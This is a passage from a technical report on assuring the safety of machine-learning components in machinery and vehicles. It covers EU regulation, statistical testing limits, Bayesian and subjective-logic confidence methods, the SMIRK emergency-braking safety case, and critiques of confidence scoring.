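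The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Wolny and colleagues take it to mean systems that continue to learn during use, which excludes a model that finished learning before then. The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks most machine-learning components are covered, because their behaviour evolved during training and the effects appear in operation. Almost all the models discussed so far finish learning before use, so whether the term covers them depends on which interpretation is adopted.

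A second list in the regulation includes protective devices that detect people, such as a worker detector that stops a robot arm. The manufacturer can assess such a device itself if it follows a harmonised standard that covers the product. Otherwise it needs a notified body. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation addresses AI yet, so the worker detector currently needs a notified body however "self-evolving" is interpreted.

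This could change once a suitable standard exists. Wolny and colleagues' reading is that the manufacturer could then assess the detector without an outside body. The AI Act classifies a safety component as high-risk only if it needs outside assessment, so the detector would also no longer be high-risk. The new AI requirements for machinery would not apply either, because they cover only high-risk systems. The detector's legal obligations would therefore depend on whether the standard was finished, however dangerous its failures are.

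The gesture model is a harder case because it estimates whether people are giving way, not whether they are present, so it may not count as a device that detects people. If it does not, it needs a notified body under Intertek's reading but probably not under Wolny and colleagues'.

The manufacturer might also argue that the gesture model is not a safety component, since its purpose is to let the robot move faster. The amended AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems that serve only purposes such as performance or convenience, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The robot passes close to people because of the model's output, so this argument would probably fail.

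Where a notified body is necessary, Locherer and colleagues describe three routes:

- The notified body examines one specimen and its documentation, and the manufacturer ensures that later units match it.
- The notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality management system.
- The notified body examines the individual unit that the manufacturer wants to sell.

None of these routes specifies how the notified body should judge a learned model, and Locherer and colleagues see a lack of systematic methods that notified bodies accept. They propose an assurance argument with claims precise enough to turn each safety requirement into a measurable property of the model.

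The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, which will not be legally binding but could clarify the meaning of "self-evolving". According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on protection against cyberattacks. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

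## How far testing can establish a low failure probability

A test with 100,000 images was enough to check the stop-sign recogniser's target failure probability of 0.002. Other safety functions have far lower targets, and each tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many test cases. The main dispute about the target claim is whether evidence from design and analysis may make up for test cases that nobody can collect.

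### Testing without a failure

The shortest test that can confirm a target is one in which the model never fails. A model that fails with probability *p* per case gets through *n* independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the testers want confidence level *CL*, a model exactly at the target *p* may get through at most 1 − *CL* of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *CL*.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

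*n* ≥ ln(1 − *CL*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For small *p* this is about 3/*p* at 95% confidence and 9.2/*p* at 99.99%.

| Target | Failure-free cases at 95% | Failure-free cases at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,099 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,030 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 9.2 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 92 million |

Good models often fail such a test. A model whose failure probability is a tenth of the target still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in the test for 95% confidence, and a 60% chance in the test for 99.99% confidence. Testers can allow a few failures, but then they need more test cases.

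For the factory robot, the mortality criterion gave a target of one in 500,000, or one in 5,000 if slower passing and the scanner make most errors harmless. At 99.99% confidence, the stricter target needs 4.6 million failure-free cases, which would take more than nine years to collect in a factory that produces 500,000 cases a year. The looser target needs about 46,000 cases, or five weeks. Testing is therefore practical for the manufacturer only if the harm from errors is limited.

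For driving, testing is measured in distance rather than cases. To show with 95% confidence that a car averages at least 3.85 million km between collisions, testers must drive it about three times that distance, or about 11.6 million km, without a collision. Deaths are much rarer, at about one per 100 million miles on American roads. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches this average. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the developers changed the software in that time, the earlier miles would strictly be evidence only about the old version.

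### The limit for very strict targets

Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the same formula, demonstrating this through testing would take 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for about 340 years. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and also Butler and Finelli, argued that nobody could establish strong confidence in such a figure before an aircraft enters service, because testing would take too long and engineers could not convincingly show that the software was free of faults.

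Regulators responded in different ways. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities accept evidence of good development practice instead of asking for a failure probability for design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two "legs", one about the quality of production and one about independent checks, which include statistical testing. The nuclear systems concerned usually have less extreme targets because each is one of several layers of protection.

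The aviation solution is hard to apply to learned models, because it relies on development practices designed for programmed software. Bishop and colleagues point out that adding a safety monitor doesn't reduce the number of test miles needed either, because nobody can estimate how well a monitor works for a particular vehicle without testing it on that vehicle. To claim a lower failure probability than the test can show, developers need information from other sources.

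### Weighting robustness by use

An ordinary test case shows how the model treats one input. It would be worth more if the testers also knew how the model treats the inputs around it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by a team led from the University of Liverpool, uses this idea to estimate the failure probability of a classifier:

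1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer.
2. Estimate how often operation will present an input from each cell, using data collected in operation.
3. Estimate how often the model gives a wrong answer within each cell, by generating random inputs there.
4. Weight the cells' error rates by how often the cells occur, and add them up.

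If *oᵢ* is the probability that the next input comes from cell *i*, and λᵢ is the model's error rate in that cell, the overall failure probability is

λ = Σ *oᵢ*λᵢ.

The third step reduces the work because a computer can generate as many inputs as the testers like, and nobody has to label them, since each inherits the right answer of its cell. For rare errors, the testers break the search into stages. For example, a probability of one in a million generated inputs can be split into six stages with a probability of one in ten each. With 1,000 samples per stage, the testers need thousands of samples rather than millions.

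The results give reason for caution. In one demonstration, the inputs were points on a square, which the team divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated failure probability was 0.0083, and the 97.5% confidence upper bound was barely higher. But the model had misclassified 8% of its test points, nearly ten times the estimate. The test error was also above the bound in two similar demonstrations.

Cells without any labelled data probably explain much of this gap. For such a cell, the team treats the model's most frequent answer as the correct one, so a model that is wrong throughout the cell appears to make no mistakes. The team states the assumption behind this rule and hopes that later research will relax it. Until then, the method measures consistency as much as correctness where data are missing.

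Photographs are harder still, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The team compresses the images into a few features, uses these to estimate how common each kind of image is, and examines only a sample of cells. Its confidence bound accounts for the sampling of cells but not for uncertainty in the frequencies or the error rates. The omitted uncertainty could easily exceed a target of one in a million.

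### Redundant design

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework BMW used to develop and gain approval for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The engineers design the car with redundant parts, measure each part separately and calculate how failures combine. This avoids what the paper calls the "approval trap", which is building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by driving.

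Their introductory example has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2),

which is the average of all possible values, weighted by how well they fit the data, if every value was equally plausible beforehand. This gives *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian with probability

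*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to get the same estimate by testing the whole system. The design cuts the data needed by a factor of 100, and the reduction would be larger for stricter targets with more redundancy.

The figure is an average rather than a bound, so it can't be compared directly with a target that carries a confidence level. Putting a 95% upper bound for each sensor into the formula gives about 6 × 10⁻⁵, nearly six times as much. That is still far lower than testing the whole system on 1,000 encounters could establish.

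Whether the two sensors fail independently matters more. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition, such as dense spray, that blinds both the lidar and the radar. The system then fails at least nine times as often as calculated. The 1,000 test encounters have about a 90% chance of including no such case, so the engineers would probably miss the problem. To rule it out by random testing alone, they would need about as many encounters as the design was supposed to save.

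Werling and colleagues know this and devote much of the framework to shared causes. They note that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background, and that rain shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance. The engineers therefore estimate performance separately for each hazardous situation and build a network of probabilities that links the sensors to common influences. They look for these influences with designed experiments on a test track. In one constructed example, changing one factor at a time over 100 runs failed to reveal that the orientation of an obstructing vehicle mattered. A 96-run plan covering every combination of four factors revealed this and showed that the effect depended on speed.

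Such experiments find shared causes much faster than random driving, but only among the factors the experimenters chose to vary. Werling and colleagues accept that using sensors that work on different principles reduces common influences without eliminating them, and that failures are too rare to estimate the remaining dependence well. The factor of 100 therefore depends on the argument that the engineers have found every important shared cause. That argument has some physical basis for camera, lidar and radar, but it would be much weaker for two neural networks processing the same image.

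### Counting what was known beforehand

By the time a system is tested, engineers have usually learned something about it through years of development. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates these probabilities with the results. However, few assessors can justify a whole probability distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only one or two beliefs and the calculation uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with them.

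For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than the American average for fatal accidents. The worst case for the other 10% is a car just worse than the average, since a much worse one would soon have a fatal accident. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95% confidence. The test drive must be long enough that the worse car would complete it without a fatality about 47% of the time. That takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

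The result depends heavily on the starting belief. With 50% confidence at the start, the same calculation requires about 273 million miles, so the prior knowledge saves almost nothing. With 95% confidence, it requires no miles at all. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes an unsolved problem, which is how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety that people now want from self-driving cars.

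### Building confidence from past operation

Bishop and colleagues avoid part of this problem by trying to show only that a vehicle will get through a limited period, such as the next year, without a mishap. This is a smaller claim than that it meets a very strict target for its whole life. If the vehicle gets through that period, the added experience supports a claim about a longer period or a larger fleet, a process they call bootstrapping confidence.

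In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have such faults, let *x* be the probability that it would have got through its past operation anyway. Let *k* be the length of the planned operation as a multiple of the past. After past operation without a mishap, the probability that the planned operation also goes well is

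[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*].

Since *x* is unknown, the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest probability of no mishap in the next period. A system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that hardly ever fails is unlikely to fail in the next period, so the worst value lies between these extremes. With *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the worst value of *x* is about 0.69, and the probability of no mishap is 0.94.

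The table, with values from Bishop and colleagues, shows how large *P* must be.

| Planned operation compared with past | *P* for 90% confidence | *P* for 95% confidence | *P* for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as long | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 times as long | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Equally long | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| A fifth as long | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| A twenty-fifth as long | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

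In the bottom rows, most of the evidence comes from past operation, and even a sceptical assessor can reach a useful conclusion. In the top row, the assessor ends up little more confident than before.

A growing fleet uses up the period faster. Bishop and colleagues describe a maker of vehicles for a controlled site, such as a factory or a mine, who runs five vehicles for two years. With *P* = 0.92, these 120 vehicle-months support 95% confidence in another 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If the maker adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the period at 15 months or more. *P* comes from outside the calculation, but given *P*, the maker can calculate the risk of each production plan.

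Aircraft makers could reason in a similar way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification may provide only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had by then completed over 62 million. The tests can't support a prediction for the aircraft type's whole life, but they can support one for the first six months with a few aircraft. Those flights then support a prediction for the next six months.

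The assumption that a system may be perfect fits learned models poorly. A gesture model that made 18 errors in 10,000 test cases certainly has faults, so *P* is zero for the model. Assuming possible perfection makes sense only for the whole robot, where a simple scanner may prevent the errors from causing harm. Bishop and colleagues expect high values of *P* mainly for simple safety monitors in controlled environments. For cars on public roads, they replace perfection with a failure rate too low to matter in the period concerned. If an assessor is 80% confident that a car causes at most one accident in 100 million km, and accepts a 10% risk of an accident during the trial, a month of testing with one car justifies a month with three cars.

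A single mishap eliminates this form of confidence. Even a good fleet will eventually have a few mishaps, and Bishop and colleagues do not yet have a replacement for that stage. They also assume that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Later work relaxes this assumption. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions methods for applying existing evidence to a new version if there is reason to think the new version is an improvement.

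*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a similar approach to a new environment. In its example, the assessor starts out 80% confident, and the vehicle moves from a place where 14% of scenarios are adverse to one where 9% are. After 200 scenarios in the new place without a failure, confidence is 84.4%. Including 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old place raises it to 89.9%, and adding more old scenarios hardly helps. Old evidence is therefore useful after a change, but it can't replace new evidence.

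### Whether evidence from development should count

The Fraunhofer structure would exclude some of this evidence, because Kläs and colleagues do not let construction and analysis support the target claim. How much the other methods conflict with this rule depends on which information from development they use.

Redundancy conflicts with it least. Engineers already use the system's architecture to derive the component's target, as with the digital map in the stop-sign example. They could take BMW's voting rule into account at the same step, and the 1,000 encounters with each sensor would be ordinary testing. The argument would also need a claim that the sensors fail independently, supported by evidence from the track experiments. That is evidence from analysis, but the derived target has no basis without it.

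The group objects that robustness evidence does not show how often the remaining faults will cause failures. Weighting robustness by use answers this objection by estimating that frequency. Its weaknesses are that it treats the model's own answers as correct and has to estimate how often inputs occur in use. A team could use the method to look for weak regions, then check those regions with real, labelled cases. The results would help improve the model under the ALARP claim, but the target claim would still rest on the test.

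The real disagreement is about prior confidence. Under the Fraunhofer rule, a good development process contributes nothing to the target claim. An engineer may reasonably find this wasteful, because if two models each pass 3,000 cases, the one built by a careful team is more trustworthy than the one built by a careless team. But there is no accepted way to quantify care, and the choice of number matters a great deal. In the road example, raising prior confidence from 50% to 95% removes the need for any testing, and the person who chooses the figure may have a financial interest in selling the car. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong.

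The Fraunhofer rule is better for deciding whether a target has been met. Prior confidence is more useful for deciding how many robots to put into service first, because somebody has to make a judgement there anyway and new evidence will soon correct it. The development log from the ALARP claim would be the natural support for that judgement. If the log is used this way, an auditor who finds it unreliable should also question the size of the first fleet.

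### Discounting doubtful test data

All these calculations assume that the labels are correct and the images are representative. If either assumption is not quite true, the test results deserve less weight. Kläs and colleagues add the share of wrong labels to the failure probability. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) instead uses subjective logic, which represents how much evidence there is as well as whether it supports or contradicts a claim.

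Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For *r* passes and *s* failures,

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

If the assessor's belief in the quality of the data is only *t*, both belief and disbelief in the result are multiplied by *t*, and the rest becomes uncertainty. The expected probability of success is the resulting belief plus half of the uncertainty.

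Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) apply this to a model that passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5%, against a target of 98%. A check of 1,000 labels finds three wrong. The data supplier also states that the data are 99.5% representative but gives no counts. Reading this statement as a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01 reproduces their result.

| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
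|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% |
| Plus the label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% |
| Plus the supplier's statement | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% |

The expected recall of 98.76% is still above the target, but the model fails because the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 97%, which is below the target.

Under the additive rule, the same 200 failures contribute 0.5% and the wrong labels 0.3%, which leaves a recall of 99.2%. With a 95% upper bound on each share, recall is at least 98.6%, and the model passes. At the 99.99% confidence level that Kläs and colleagues prefer, the lower bound on recall drops to about 97.8% and the model fails, mainly because the label check covered only 1,000 labels.

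For the labels alone, the two methods nearly agree, giving 99.25% and 99.2%. Their overall results differ because of the supplier's statement, since the additive rule has no term for unrepresentative data. Kläs and colleagues leave biased and incomplete data sets to future work. A team could add such a term by assuming that the model fails in all of the missing 0.5% of cases. The recall would then be 98.7%, almost the same as the expected value from subjective logic.

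The bounds would still differ, because the additive rule treats doubt as a share of cases that may fail, while subjective logic treats it as a lack of evidence. An uncertainty of 0.015 corresponds to only about 131 tests, so the other 39,869 in effect don't count. Running ten times as many tests would raise the effective number to only about 132. Passing therefore requires better evidence that the data are representative, which is a sensible incentive when a supplier has offered a percentage without evidence to support it.

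However, the size of the discount is partly a matter of convention, because the 2 in the formulas and the equal division of uncertainty are defaults that an assessor can change. With these defaults, uncertainty above 0.004 rules out the stop-sign target of 0.002 even if the model never fails, so the method would reject almost any model with a strict target. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, acknowledge that attempts to quantify confidence in an argument involve uncertainty and subjective judgement.

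The additive rule is easier to defend where the team has counted the defects, as with labels, because each term is a frequency that somebody can recheck. Subjective logic is more useful for finding the undocumented statement that weakens the case most. In this case, that is the supplier's 99.5% figure, and the auditor should ask for the data behind it before anyone collects more test images.

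## What applied cases and auditors' experience show

A generic structure is useful only if a team can fill it in for a real component and someone outside the team can judge the result. Both are hard to study because manufacturers usually keep their safety arguments confidential. The most complete public case for a learned component covers SMIRK, a system that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian.

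### A complete case for emergency braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a two-year Swedish project in which researchers and engineers from several companies applied all six stages of AMLAS, York's requirements-based method. York's researchers gave the team a workshop but did not take part in the work. The team published the software, the data and the safety case.

It kept the conditions of use as simple as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. The system works in four steps:

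1. A radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. It compresses the image and tries to reconstruct it, and a large reconstruction error marks the object as an anomaly.
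4. If the object passes this check and a few simple rules (pedestrians don't fly, for example), the car brakes with full force.

The hazard analysis found two ways the system could cause harm. It may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it may brake for something harmless, which the driver has almost no chance to counteract. The team calls this second hazard ghost braking, and the anomaly check is meant to prevent it.

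All the images came from the simulator. The team scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance. It added 100 scenarios with cones, cubes and other shapes for which the car should not brake. No figure appears in more than one data set. The developers trained the detector on three adults in casual or business clothes, while the verification data contain a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the verification on 208,884 images.

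| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

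The detector also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with other objects, and repeated them with small random changes. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, the car began to brake at the first possible moment. It never braked for a harmless object. The verifiers concluded that the component met every requirement.

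### What an auditor could find in the results

The published counts don't fully support that conclusion. The specification allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the test applied a limit of 3%. With the anomaly check, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, which meets only the looser limit. Without the check, the component meets the stricter limit but makes too many false detections. So neither version meets all the requirements as written. One of the two limits may be a mistake, but an auditor could not accept the claim until the team had said which one.

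The anomaly check also causes a problem that is not visible in the overall figures. Of the 2,762 misses it added, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. All the added misses occurred within 50 metres, where the component missed him in about 9% of images, above the 7% limit. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, so the check probably treated him as an anomaly. The team looked separately at the child, whom the detector alone recognised least reliably, and showed that the limits held for children, but it did not do the same for the worker. The whole-system tests did not reveal the problem either, because only four of the 25 original scenarios included him and the car braked in all four.

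Two other scenarios ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit the pedestrian at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. The team counted the test as passed because the car started braking when a collision was imminent, as required. Perhaps no braking system could do better from that distance, but the argument needs to include an acceptable rate for such collisions.

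The team took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate. Anyone who reuses a structure can be tempted to reuse its example numbers too. The Fraunhofer target claim would require the author to derive the limit from the harm that failures cause. The ALARP claim would also raise the question of whether to add construction workers to the simulated training data, since doing so would probably cost little.

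A test against a Fraunhofer target would also need more varied data. The verification set shows only three people, and the simulated car stood still while the camera recorded them. A confidence bound that treated the images as independent would be very weak evidence of how the component would respond to anyone else.

### What the team found hard

Some of the team's difficulties came from the simulator. A real street has many objects that are not pedestrians, but a simulation contains only what somebody puts in it. The detector learned to distinguish people from simple shapes only after the developers added cylinders to its training data. The team considers it an open question how to specify such negative examples for synthetic data.

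The test measures also confused people. A detection counts as correct only if the box around the pedestrian overlaps the true box by at least half, measured as intersection over union. If the detector finds a distant child but draws the box too large, the team records a false detection, even though braking would be right. The first row of the table has a different problem, because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian, the detector and anomaly check together found about 98%. The team recommends training everyone on a project in what its measures mean.

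The team needed several attempts at the anomaly check. Given the whole image, the check could detect nightfall or heavy fog but not a cone on the road, because the background obscured the difference. The team therefore gave it only the area around the detected object. It still could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so the system switches it off at distances below 10 metres.

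Liability was another obstacle. The companies were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest they were responsible for the system's safety, so the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what. This was a reasonable compromise for a research demonstrator, but in a commercial case it would leave an auditor unable to check whether the people who verified the model were competent and independent.

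### Other applications

The other public examples leave out more. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* uses a goods-delivery vehicle that learns by trial and error to reach its destination. The researchers plan to extend the example to a full demonstration on a physical robot, which will require evidence that behaviour learned in simulation carries over to the real machine. The example has already exposed a difficulty with the AMLAS stages, because developers define the reward in stage 4, but the reward influences which situations the vehicle explores and therefore the data they assess in stage 3. An auditor who has approved the data may have to review it again whenever the developers change the reward.

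The requirements for the German regional train's track detector still lack numerical thresholds, and the British nuclear regulator's work on weld inspection and waste sorting was not a formal approval of a finished case. In healthcare, safety cases are still uncommon outside medical devices and information systems, according to *What can safety cases offer for patient safety?*, THIS Institute's study of their use at several sites. A hospital that received a safety case for a learned diagnostic model might therefore have nobody experienced in judging one.

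No published case seems to argue both Fraunhofer claims in full for a real product. The group's own examples each cover only part of the argument. The stop-sign calculation shows how to support the target claim but uses assumed numbers, and the pyAC notebook covers the quality of test data. Wolny and colleagues found in 2025 that no detailed safety case for AI in machinery was available. One of them, Rasmus Adler, helped devise the two-claim structure, so he would probably have known of a machinery case that used it.

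They also report a 2022 literature review in which Neto and colleagues compiled many approaches to assuring AI with safety cases. The reviewers concluded that these approaches could support development throughout a system's life and help safety engineers go beyond the conventional standards, but questioned whether practitioners could apply cases that researchers describe so abstractly. SMIRK supports this doubt, since the problem with the construction worker is visible only in the counts for each group, several levels below anything a generic structure specifies.

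### What the ExamAI workshop found

Adler and Klaes presented their proposal at a workshop held by ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. The participants came from industry, the statutory accident insurers, bodies concerned with workplace safety and standards, and national, European and international working groups on safety and AI. They discussed assurance cases as a basis for certifying autonomous machines but did not audit a finished case, so the workshop shows what informed people expect to go wrong.

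The first problem was disagreement between auditors. Ideally, every auditor would reach the same verdict on the same case, but the participants knew of no objective criteria that would ensure this. In the SMIRK case, an auditor who compares the results with the specification would reject the claim about five-frame sequences, while one who reads only the test report would accept it. They could settle that difference by looking at both documents, but they might never agree on whether three simulated people are enough, because AMLAS provides no rule for deciding this.

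The other concerns were trade secrets, cost and scarce expertise, which make fixed lists attractive. On trade secrets, Adler and Klaes stress that organisations know different things and so can find different counter-arguments. For example, a robot manufacturer may know that its customers' staff wear reflective jackets, while the supplier of the person detector knows that reflections cause errors in its model. If the supplier keeps this secret, neither company can see the danger. On cost, Adler and Klaes consider assurance cases efficient because a manufacturer can concentrate on what contributes to safety, but the workshop produced no figures comparing them with checklists.

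ExamAI recommended creating experimental spaces where companies could try out assurance cases, and publicly supporting the people who write the standards. Adler and Klaes point out that small firms can rarely afford to take part in standardisation, and that universities may gain little from it. ExamAI also recommended a cultural change, which would require safety engineers to move away from checklists and AI developers to adopt the rigour that safety work demands.

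### How good is the evidence for assurance cases?

Even a perfectly completed case may not make a system safer than some other use of the same money. In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found hardly any serious research on this question. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work. Accounts of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. This criticism comes from York, where Hawkins also led the development of AMLAS.

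They found just as little evidence about reuse. Argument patterns have existed since the 1990s, but very few reports describe anyone reusing them, particularly between organisations, mainly because so few people publish their experience. The claim that generic structures save effort and spread good practice is plausible but almost untested.

Some critics go further and argue that safety cases can do harm, because an engineer whose task is to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Habli and colleagues take this risk of confirmation bias seriously, but reply that weak evidence for a method is not evidence against it. A fair test would compare safety cases with an alternative, such as a detailed prescriptive standard.

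They outline such a study for aircraft software. Some projects would write a structured safety case, others a log showing that the risk from each hazard is low, and others the documents that the aviation standard DO-178C requires. Researchers would first interview and observe the engineers to find out whether their understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards had improved. They would then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but reduce such events for an aircraft that taxis by itself.

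If that is right, assurance cases should help most with learned models, because both the problem and the solution are new. Nobody has yet run the study, and it would be expensive. Habli and colleagues think observing single projects in their industrial setting is more realistic. For the Fraunhofer structure, a researcher could record whether the ALARP claim ever led a team to make an improvement it would otherwise have skipped.

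### Why a confidence score should not decide deployment

When auditors disagree, one response is to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. The assessor rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a score for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. They reproduced each proposal's own example where they could, then altered it to see whether the result still made sense. For nine of the twelve techniques, they found a case where the result did not make sense.

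One of Graydon and Holloway's examples is an argument that a system's developers have dealt with 21 hazards. The technique gives the top claim a sufficiency score of 0.80. If the evidence for one hazard turns out badly and that hazard's score falls from 0.80 to 0.05, the score for the whole argument falls only to 0.77. The technique still accepts the argument because good evidence about the other hazards masks the failure, but an engineer would want to investigate that hazard before anyone used the system.

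They then describe 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what is known about it. The score drops from 0.77 to 0.08, and the technique now rejects the argument. The verdict therefore depends on how finely the hazards happen to be divided.

With another technique, doubts about the hazard analysis hardly change the result. When confidence that the analysts found every hazard falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90% to 86%.

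People's ratings are unreliable inputs, too. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway discuss, 31 master's students rated the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same argument again, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. Experienced auditors may be more consistent, but that would need to be tested.

Graydon and Holloway do not dispute the probability theory behind the techniques, but they argue that whoever proposes a technique must show that ordinary safety engineers get trustworthy results from it. Until then, they argue, nobody can justify relying on it to decide which critical systems to deploy. The same argument applies to Herd and Burton's subjective logic, which was not among the twelve techniques.

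The 0.9999 in the Fraunhofer target claim concerns only the test result, not the probability that the whole argument is correct. The calculation also responds more safely to arbitrary divisions. With no misses in 100,000 images, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.00009. If the testers split the images into two equal groups, calculate a bound for each and average them, the result rises to about 0.00018, which is more cautious.

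*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since presented a new method for calculating confidence that uses the way an argument breaks its claims into smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the method as simple, systematic and sound. Graydon and Holloway's objection concerns results in practice, so mathematical soundness would not answer it. Answering it would take trials in which different assessors use the method on the same argument and get similar scores, and evidence that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

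### Recording the case against

Assurance 2.0, the approach this method belongs to, uses more than a score to assess confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess it from four perspectives: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the argument withstands challenge, and what risks remain. The challenges are defeaters, the recorded reasons for doubt that Adelard's templates also use. The case's author must keep each defeater and the response to it in the case, so that an auditor can see which doubts the team considered and judge the answers.

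This is the best available reply to the charge of confirmation bias, because it makes looking for objections part of the author's job. A large case may face hundreds of objections, so the author must decide which to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which recommends Assurance 2.0 for the most capable AI models, suggests considering how much an objection would damage the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

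In the SMIRK case, the defeater "the anomaly check rejects construction workers" would come near the top of the list. It contradicts the claim that the component recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance, the test results already support it, and testing a few more simulated figures would show whether it is true of other workers. "The results may not hold on a real road" would weaken an argument about a real car even more, but resolving it would require a new set of data. The team avoids that defeater by limiting its claim to the simulator.

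Recording defeaters does not help with doubts that nobody on the team thinks of. It also lets authors fill the record with weak objections they can easily answer. Allowing outsiders to add objections reduces both problems, but they need access to the case, and trade secrets make that difficult.

### A shared example open to criticism

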